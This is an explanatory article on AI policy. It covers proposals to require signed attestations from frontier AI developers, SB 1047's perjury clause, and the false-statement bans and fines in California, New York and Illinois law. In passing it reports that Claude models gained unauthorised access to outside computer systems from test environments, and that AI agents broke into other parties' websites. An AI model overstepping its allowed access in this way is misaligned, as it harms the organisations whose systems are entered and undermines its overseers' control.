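# Mandatory attestations by AI developers and their staff

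## What an attestation is and what a signature can change

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. The person or company that signs it, called the signatory, does so to let others rely on the statement and hold the signatory to it. Several industries already depend on attestations. In the United States, for example, the chief executives of listed companies must certify their companies' financial reports. Proposals to extend the practice to artificial intelligence would legally require attestations from the companies that develop advanced AI systems, from their executives, or from their employees in general.

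The companies concerned develop "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Laws in California, New York and Illinois single out the "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders learn about these models mostly from the companies themselves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the companies' practices as often highly opaque, which leaves developers and the evaluators they hire to do most of the checking of safety claims. Incidents disclosed in 2026 made that dependence harder to ignore. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed test incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity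 Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Attestations and their neighbours

A disclosure provides information without requiring any particular person to vouch for it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a report on each new model, summarizing the risk assessments and their results. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out a separate filing that covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, but not whether a model is safe. Either document would become an attestation if an identifiable signatory declared its contents true.

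A promise concerns what someone will do. For example, on 29 September 2026 executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The executives did not vouch for the condition of any model by signing it.

An audit opinion comes from a third party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" to mean verifying a developer's claims and also measuring its practices against standards. It notes that a company's own statements may draw on deep inside knowledge but come from a party with a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but too little access. An attestation does not remove the conflict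 of interest. At best, it gives the insider a reason to be careful. Attestations and audits can also work together, because auditors at the lower levels of assurance the paper describes rely heavily on information from the company, and someone could sign for that information.

A licence is permission from the government. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would create something close to a licensing requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. Under an attestation rule, the developer decides whether to release the model and can be held responsible afterwards if its statement was false.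 A legislature could combine the two by refusing permission until someone has signed an attestation.

Two quite different proposals go under the name of attestation. A safety attestation concerns a particular AI system, its tested risks or its safeguards. It might read:

> "I, the head of safety at Company A, state to the Department of Commerce, under penalty of perjury, that to my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry and based on the test report of 20 February 2027, Model M in the form customers receive did not on 1 March 2027 reach the high-risk level for cyberattacks in our published framework."

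A conduct affirmation is a general statement by a person about their own obedience to the law:

> "In my work at Company A over the past year I have obeyed the law, and I will continue to obey it."

Few people in a company know enough to sign the first sentence, while anyone can sign the second. But the second gives the recipient almost no information about a model, because an engineer who has broken no law could truthfully sign it on the day the company releases a dangerous system.

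### The parts of a statement

The sample safety attestation has eight elements, and a drafter can alter any of them while leaving the rest alone.

| Element | Words in the sample | A change and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | "I, the head of safety" | If only "Company A" signs, no individual has vouched for anything |
| Subject | "Model M in the form that customers receive" | "Model M without its safeguards" extends the claim to what a thief or an insider could do with it |
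| Date | "on 1 March 2027" | "at all times since release" makes the signatory answer for every update |
| Standard | "did not reach the high-risk level … in our published framework" | "is safe" replaces a test result with a judgement |
| Knowledge qualifier | "to my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry" | Without these words the signatory guarantees the fact; with only "to my knowledge", ignorance is an excuse |
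| Evidence relied on | "the test report of 20 February 2027" | "all tests known to the company" means that one unfavourable result left out can make the statement false |
| Recipient | "to the Department of Commerce" | "to our customers" moves a false statement towards the law of fraud and contract |
| Sanction | "under penalty of perjury" | Without these words the claim is the same, but a prosecutor must turn to another offence |

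An attestation's date matters more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. They recommend that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions fail. By the same reasoning, an attestation dated 1 March is weak evidence about the model in June unless the signatory has a duty to correct it.

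An attestation can be true and still miss the real danger, depending on what it covers. Claude reached outside systems from evaluation environments, so an attestation about a model "in the form that customers receive" would not have covered those cases. To cover them, the signatory would have to vouch for the test environment and its internet connections.

The sample takes its standard from the company's frontier AI framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. That makes the claim easy to check, but it may be undemanding because the company wrote the threshold. An outside standard may be stricter but harder to attest to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its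 catastrophic risk. Two honest experts with the same test results could disagree about whether a developer's mitigation meets that definition.

### Fact, opinion and future conduct

The legal force of an attestation depends mostly on whether it states a fact, an opinion or a promise. "Model M completed none of the twelve attack tasks in the February test" is a statement of fact about the present or past. Records can show it to be false, whatever the signatory believed. "The safeguards on Model M are adequate" is an opinion. Later harm does not prove that the signatory lied, because a sincere opinion can be wrong. An accuser would have to show that the signatory did not hold the opinion, or that it implied facts that were untrue, such as tests that nobody had run. "We will withdraw Model M if it completes such a task" is a promise about future conduct. When signed, it can be true or false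 only as a report of what the company intends, so a company that later changes its mind has broken a promise but has not lied.

Requiring someone to attest that a model "is safe" sounds strict but may bind the signatory very little. A statement about named tests run on a named date exposes the signatory to much more liability, but it doesn't cover anything the tests missed, so the drafter gives up breadth to get precision.

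The sample conduct affirmation mixes the categories. "I have obeyed the law" is phrased as a statement of fact but contains a legal conclusion that an engineer may not be competent to draw. "I will continue to obey it" is a promise to do what the law already requires.

### Perjury and other false statements

Perjury is the crime of lying under oath. In the United States, a person can also commit it by signing a false declaration "under penalty of perjury". Broadly, the prosecutor must prove that the signatory wilfully made a statement they did not believe, and that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have affected the decision of the person relying on it. A draft of SB 1047, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual certificate of compliance, and would have widened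 the crime of perjury to cover it.

It is a federal crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a US agency on a matter within its responsibility, even if the statement is not made under oath and the form does not mention perjury. Anyone who lies in a filing to the Department of Commerce already risks prosecution. Requiring a named person to sign the filing mainly establishes who made the statement and exactly what they said.

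Both kinds of offence punish lies but not honest mistakes. The state of mind requirement is what an accuser must prove about the signatory, whether knowledge, recklessness or mere negligence. Civil rules can set a lower requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids developers from "knowingly" making inaccurate statements in their reports on models, whereas the New York State Legislature omitted that word and excused statements that were both in good faith and reasonable. On its face, the New York wording can apply to a developer that sincerely believed an inaccurate statement but had no good reason to.

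### How a signature might change behaviour

An attestation requirement may change behavior before anyone signs. A head of safety who must sign a statement about a test report has a reason to read the report, ask which tests the team left out, and refuse to sign if the answers are poor. She may also demand sub-certifications, which are signed statements from the subordinates whose work she relies on. The requirement could also help her resist pressure inside the company. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule, and an objection that signing would be unlawful is harder to dismiss than a request for another week.

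A signature requirement could also encourage people to avoid uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues recount research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of such knowledge beneath formal compliance. If a statement covers only what the signatory knows, subordinates can protect her by keeping bad news from her. The words "after reasonable inquiry" are meant to prevent this, though someone still has to decide how much inquiry is reasonable. Common industry practice need not settle that question. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the tug lacked a working radio receiver, although other tugs commonly lacked one too.

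A signature also creates proof of what the signatory claimed to know. After an accident, executives can say that the warning never reached them, which is often hard to disprove in a large organisation. A dated statement that names the test report narrows the dispute to whether the report supported the statement. The record can also help a careful signatory. Kierans and colleagues argue that documents showing real engagement with risks can reduce a developer's risk of liability, since US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. A company might therefore welcome the paperwork and fill it with cautious wording that protects the signatory more than it informs the reader.

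Finally, a signature raises the cost of lying. A simple model shows how high the cost must be. Suppose the signatory knows that the statement is false. Signing brings a gain G, such as the profit from releasing a model on time. With probability p someone later proves the lie, and the signatory then loses L, which includes fines, damages, reputation and any part of the gain that a court takes back. On average the lie is worth G − p × L, against zero for honesty. It does not pay if

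p × L > G.

If a lie would gain $50 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being proved, 0.1 × L must exceed $50 million to deter it, so L, the loss if the lie is proved, must be more than $500 million. The loss must exceed $100 million if the chance of proof is one in two, and $5 billion if it is one in a hundred. The New York State Legislature capped the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which by itself would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 at a one-in-ten chance of proof.

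Those sums are for the company. An officer usually gains far less from a false signature, perhaps a $1 million bonus, and at the same odds a personal loss above $10 million outweighs that gain. A prison sentence or the end of a career may well be as bad for the officer as losing that much. This is the best economic argument for asking a person to sign as well as a company. The argument is weaker if the company pays the officer's fines and legal costs, or can replace a reluctant signatory with a compliant one.

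The model also depends heavily on p, which a signature barely changes. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no systematic means of checking compliance, so enforcement must rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If attestations were added to such a law, liars would have little reason to expect a penalty. Audits and whistleblower protection raise p directly. The inequality describes only deliberate lies. A signatory who sincerely believes a mistaken test result isn't weighing a gain against a loss, so the signature can help in that case only by making her ask questions.

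### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US statute appears to require a named officer or employee of a frontier developer to attest to a model's safety. The state laws put their duties on the company. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). New York's regulator will prescribe the form of the state's disclosure filing and could conceivably ask for a signature, but the contents listed in the statute are ownership and contact details.

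Federal proposals would require signatures from people outside the developer. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the lead auditor must sign to certify the results of each annual compliance audit. For the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation must also report at least every six months. Its responsible official must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, mentions no matching certificate from the developer's own officers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which describes Anthropic's draft federal bill, lists testing, published safety plans and registered outside evaluators, but no such certificate.

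Congress may take the matter up in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press expects this to be difficult, given the pace of legislation and President Trump's resistance to anything that might hinder the industry. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that include wider incident reporting, more room for strict state laws, and disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. It does not list a requirement for an officer's signature.

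## An officer's signature under California's SB 1047 and later bills

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a senior officer of each frontier developer to sign a yearly statement that the company had met its safety duties. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Between those months, legislators added a provision that exposed the signer to a perjury charge for a false statement, then removed it.

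The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a June amendment narrowed it to those whose computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers of such models would have had to guard them against theft, be able to shut them down promptly, and write and follow a "safety and security protocol" describing how the company tests a model and manages its risks. By signing, the officer would have told the state that the company had met these requirements.

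### Certificates under penalty of perjury

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied the threat of perjury to a certificate made before training. A developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and in return was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

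Developers that could make the determination only after training and testing the model had to file a release certificate with their test methods and results. A developer that could not make the determination at all had to file an annual certificate of compliance, "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". Neither certificate mentioned perjury yet.

The bill's 16 April version added "under penalty of perjury" to both. It also renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer had to predict a model's capabilities before training only if it wanted the lighter duties. The 5 June version lowered the confidence required for the exemption. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, a phrase the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

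By 3 July, the bill no longer contained the exemption or the pre-training certificate. The California Legislature's text of that date still required a certificate within 30 days of a model's first release and another each year, both under penalty of perjury. Unlike the 5 June version, it also required the annual certificate to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance.

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to file | Where the bill named an officer to sign | Where perjury applied |
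|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Pre-training, release and annual certificates | Annual certificate | Pre-training certificate |
| 16 April and 5 June | The same, with the exemption now optional | Annual certificate | All three |
| 3 July | Release and annual certificates | Annual certificate | Both |
| Final bill, August | Release and annual "statements of compliance" | Both | Neither |

Until August, the bill specified a signatory only for the annual certificate. It required the others from "a developer", which could be a corporation. The corporation could have chosen a junior employee to sign on its behalf, and that employee would have risked prison despite having little power over the release.

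### The dispute over perjury

Business groups objected to the clause early. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's penalties excessively harsh and gave the perjury clause as an example. In a later letter organised by the startup investor Y Combinator, about 140 AI startups warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

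Some critics raised scientific objections. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that developers could not possibly account for a model's hazardous capabilities before training it. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected that leading researchers disagreed about which protections would be "appropriate in light of the risks", as the bill required, a problem that would remain after training. A developer would still have to declare under penalty of perjury that it had appropriate protections.

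*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a paper from the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, gave the example of a criminal who writes his own malicious code and uses an AI model only for the harmless-looking email that carries it. The group worried that the model's developer might then be investigated for perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. It predicted that developers would leave the state.

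Wiener replied that the critics had misdescribed perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes his answer to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He said that harms resulting from a model and wrong predictions about its performance were not perjury either. Brookings agreed, and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove.

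Wiener had the stronger legal argument. Failing to foresee misuse isn't perjury, and the phishing example would be perjury only if the developer had lied in its certificate. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* came closer to the actual rule. It warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division could mean jail, which is true if the developer knows the representation is false.

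The scientific objection also partly weakens its proponents' case, because if experts disagree about which protections are appropriate, an officer can sincerely believe that hers are, and a prosecutor will struggle to prove otherwise. Suppose a chief technology officer certifies compliance in May and thieves steal the model in June. The theft may show that the company's security was poor, but it is almost no evidence of what she believed in May. If she had read a report before signing that the shutdown system failed its latest test, however, her certificate would be false, because the bill required a working capability to shut the model down, and the report would be evidence that she knew. Officers therefore risked perjury charges mainly where the duty was concrete and someone had written down the failure.

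The fear of prosecution is still reasonable. Brookings records a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause as a weapon. An investigation can damage a career even without a charge, so an officer deciding whether to sign has to consider that risk as well as the odds of conviction.

The drafters could have done more to reassure honest signatories. From April to June, the bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error about the pre-training determination as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties. The annual certificate had no matching rule. The definition of perjury protected an officer who was honestly wrong, but she would have had to learn that from a lawyer. The certificate had no words such as "to my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry", so she would have read it as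 a flat guarantee that the company had complied with every requirement, many of which depended on what was "reasonable" or "appropriate".

The bill could have limited the penalty of perjury to matters of record, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were and which documents the officer had read, and asked for the judgement of overall compliance without that penalty. This narrower clause would have addressed the complaint about uncertain science and still covered the lies that a prosecutor could realistically prove.

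### Why the clause went

Wiener removed the penalty of perjury on 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the changes as the result of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin was at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The amendments changed the "certifications" to "statements", which developers would send to the attorney general because they also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The bill now created no new criminal liability. Calvin added, without naming the law, that the statements would fall under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies.

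The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Brookings describes the revisions as partly a concession to false claims about the bill. The sponsors' side seems to have felt the same about perjury, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the amended bill notes that the only criminal penalty had been for intentionally lying on a business statement.

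In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still urged legislators to vote no despite this concession. They acknowledged that the amendments had touched on perjury but called the bill fundamentally flawed and said amendments could not fix it. By then, their main complaints were liability for harm that others cause with a model, the duty to build a shutdown capability, and the vagueness of "critical harm".

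The votes also do not suggest that the perjury clause had been the main obstacle. According to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, with the clause, and 30–9 in August, without it. The comparison is crude because lobbying had intensified over the summer and the bill had changed in many other ways. Removing the clause may have mattered more in the Assembly, which passed the bill 48–16 and never voted on a version that included it.

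### The statement in the final bill

The bill that reached the governor required a statement within 30 days after a developer first released a covered model or first used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Such use would have triggered the duty even if the developer kept the model internal. A new statement was due every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. The August amendments weakened the sanction but extended the officer's signature to the first statement by tying its rule to the one for annual statements, so the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign both.

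Each statement had to contain at least:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or help to cause, with the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, covering the materials she reviewed, the testing done to support the statement, and contact details for any third parties she relied on.

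The requirement to assess the protocol's weaknesses meant an officer could not honestly present compliance as proof of safety. She might have had to report in the same document both that the company had followed its protocol and that the protocol might fail.

The officer's account of how she verified compliance was probably the most useful part of the attestation for an investigator, because it turned her opinion into claims that someone could check. If she listed a summary of the cybersecurity tests but not the full report, the attorney general could ask why. If she listed the full report, she could not later deny having seen its warnings. The requirement did not define how much inquiry was enough, but an officer who had read only a two-page memo would have had to say so.

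Other parts of the bill gave the attorney general evidence for checking these claims. It required developers to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was available and five years afterwards. It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and it barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

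The scope of the statement was less satisfactory. The officer attested to compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. By signing, she therefore implied that she judged the risk reasonable. She also confirmed simpler matters, such as that the company had published its protocol. The deadline fell after release, so the company could launch without her signature, though an officer who expected to sign in a month had a reason to ask questions before the launch. The bill required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, but not the signed statement.

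The sanctions were weaker still. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a $200 million training run, that is at most $20 million and then $60 million. But these penalties applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false filing seldom does any of those things by itself, so the penalty would usually have followed from the underlying failure, such as missing safeguards, whether or not an officer had lied about it.

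The bill had no specific penalty for an officer who signed a false statement. But it forbade auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists a fine of $50,000 per violation for an auditor who lied. A developer's misleading statements about its protocol violated the bill only if they also violated another state law.

Brookings argues that dropping perjury might not have made much difference, because convictions are rare and lying to the government would still have brought civil liability. That is plausible for court cases but less convincing for behaviour inside a company, because an officer has much less to fear from a civil claim that the company can settle and pay for than from even a small chance of prison. The final bill kept the signature and the useful paperwork that went with it, but left most of the signer's personal risk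 to general law.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size instead of by the risks of their actual use, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The message did not cover the officer's statement or the earlier dispute over perjury, so the veto does not show whether he thought an officer should have to sign.

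### A certificate in exchange for lighter duties

The spring versions of SB 1047 also contain a template for a different arrangement, in which a developer signs a certificate to obtain legal protection. Under the limited duty exemption, a developer that certified that its model lacked hazardous capabilities did not have to maintain a safety protocol, build a shutdown capability or file the annual certificate.

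Under this kind of bargain, a developer that certifies falsely saves the entire cost of the duties it escapes, which is more than it would save by hiding a failure in a compliance report. False certificates therefore need a stronger deterrent than false reports. The temptation to lie is also greatest for the developers that should be under the most supervision, because their duties are the most expensive.

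The bill dealt with this by separating the punishment for lying from the loss of the exemption. Perjury required proof of a knowing falsehood. A developer lost the exemption if its determination was "unreasonable", meaning that the developer had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model, the federal standards institute or the Frontier Model Division had already identified it. A careless but sincere developer would not have gone to prison, but it would have owed all the duties from which it had claimed exemption.

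The same design could work for a shield against lawsuits. Legislators could protect a developer from damages if an officer certifies certain facts, and withdraw the protection if the certificate turns out to be unreasonable, without requiring proof that anyone lied. The benefit to the public would depend on what the officer certifies. A certificate that the company has signed an agreement with a federal agency is easy to check and hard to get wrong, but it is evidence only that the agreement exists. If that were enough to block a lawsuit, injured people would lose a remedy in exchange for a certificate with no information about the model. A certificate about test results would give the public more information, but it would also revive the 2024 arguments about what anyone can honestly certify.

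### Bills since SB 1047

California's next frontier AI law, SB 53, did not bring back the officer's statement. The New York and Illinois laws and Anthropic's draft federal bill do not appear to contain one either. The American AI Security Act would make the developer's own statements less important, because the National Security Agency could examine the model before release.

The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House, requires a signature from the auditor but apparently not from the developer's officers. The final version of SB 1047 required each audit report to include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results", and the FRONTIER Act has a very similar rule for its annual compliance audits. Representative Trahan is still rewriting the bill, so a later version could require an officer's certificate.

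An auditor's signature is easier to defend politically than an officer's, because auditors sell their judgement and expect to sign for it. But it cannot fully replace the officer's, because an auditor can truthfully certify conclusions drawn from a file without knowing that the developer has removed the worst test result. SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer to list what she reviewed, so she, as well as the auditor, would have had to answer for a missing report.

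## Penalties for false statements in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws that followed SB 1047 penalize developers for false statements about safety but do not require any officer to attest to such statements. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law will not require developers to have a published framework or an audit until 2028.

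The three laws are similar because New York and Illinois largely followed California. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's SB 53.

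| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false or misleading safety statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to follow the company's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
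| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Officer's signature on safety | No | No | No |

### What the ban covers

A frontier developer of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented and complied with its frontier AI framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes both prohibitions in its analysis of the bill's last major amendments, and the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same language.

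These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer that falsely denied that its model could help a thief steal $100 million would probably not break the first part of the ban, because the loss is too small.

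In another respect the ban is broader than an attestation requirement, because it applies to statements of any kind, including formal reports, blog posts and a spokesperson's answers to journalists. Under SB 1047, the officer who signed a company's statements would have risked nothing for what the company said between them. But an attestation requires someone to answer a particular question, while a company subject only to the ban can publish the required reports, say little else and face little risk of a penalty.

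The word "misleading" also covers statements that are literally true. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed none of twelve attack tasks, but omits a second test in which the model had more time and completed five. Every statement in the report is true, but a reader would underestimate what the model can do.

### Good faith and reasonableness

California and Illinois make the same exception as New York for a statement that was both in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block questions about biological weapons, based on a test with several hundred English prompts, and users soon get answers by asking in another language. If nobody had reason to expect this, the exception should protect the company. If an employee had warned in an internal memo that the team had tested only in English, the announcement may still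 have been sincere but would be hard to call reasonable.

This makes the ban easier to enforce than the perjury clause in SB 1047, which punished only deliberate lies. An attorney general does not have to prove what anyone believed if the company had no adequate basis for its claim. The legislatures chose a lower state of mind requirement and a much lighter punishment. That may be a sensible trade-off for complex technical claims, where carelessness is probably more common than fraud and always easier to prove.

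The California committee lists the exception among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents. It may be quite generous to companies in practice, because no settled standard exists for how many tests a developer should run before it says that a model cannot do something. A company that follows common industry practice can argue that its statement was reasonable, but the other companies in that industry have the same interest in making such statements. The New York and Illinois texts do not specify who must prove good faith, either. If the state must disprove it, investigators will need internal records that only the company has.

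In New York and Illinois, the first part of the ban applies to every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones. For example, neither law sets a fine for a startup that trains a model above the computing threshold, earns $400 million a year and lies about catastrophic risk. To penalize it, the state would have to rely on other law, such as its consumer-protection statutes. No individual is liable under any of these provisions, because they apply only to statements by the developer, which in practice means the company.

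### The size of the fines

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that such a cap does little to deter companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic. It notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026; at that rate, a company takes in $1 million in under half an hour.

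When the California committee first passed SB 53, the maximum fine was $10 million and the revenue threshold for a large developer was $100 million, so the fine could have reached 10 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Legislators then cut the maximum to $1 million and raised the threshold to $500 million, which lowered that share to 0.2 percent.

In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek these fines, and neither law lets injured people sue for a violation. Neither law defines what counts as a single violation. If a company publishes a false sentence in a safety report and repeats it in ten blog posts, it is unclear whether it has committed one violation or eleven, or whether leaving the report online for six months increases its liability. Because the caps are low, the total fine could depend more on how violations are counted than on the cap.

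A New York proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would fine developers for each day of a violation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports maximum fines of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could therefore cost $90 million, which is 18 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. The bill would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue.

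New York has also taken steps to make false statements easier to catch. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit is hiring and will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and help other investigators in her office. The state has founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems independently and help regulators review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Reviewers who can test a model themselves may find false claims that nobody inside the company has reported.

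States can also use older laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that attorneys general have so far generally relied on broad consumer-protection statutes in AI cases. It includes among these the cases that states have filed or are considering over AI agents that broke into other parties' websites. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law leave the remedies under older laws in place. An attorney general may well find the older statute more useful than the new one against a false claim in advertising.

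### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

The three laws also require a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. A company that breaks its framework can be fined even if it has said nothing false, because the attorney general needs to prove only that the company did not comply.

How much the duty demands depends on what the developer writes in its framework. Frameworks must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the California committee explains that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what a company writes about these subjects. The company must explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely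 with California* calls the frameworks that California and New York require identical, although New York's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while the California summary and the Illinois text use the word "approaches". A New York regulator could use the stricter wording to reject a vague framework.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In New York and Illinois, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On its face, this would let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. If the company left the old framework on its website in the meantime, the attorney general could argue that it was misleading the public about its current practice.

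Gallagher, writing about findings by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, describes how Anthropic separated its legal duty from its stronger promises. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore break its voluntary policy without violating the framework duty, though a false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk would still be banned.

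Gallagher cites a serious argument for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best safeguards. A fixed test written in 2025 could already be useless. But a company bears more legal risk for a precise promise than for a vague one, so the law gives its lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines. An officer's certificate of compliance would have the same weakness, because an officer could honestly certify compliance with a framework that contains nothing specific, and the public would learn very little from it.

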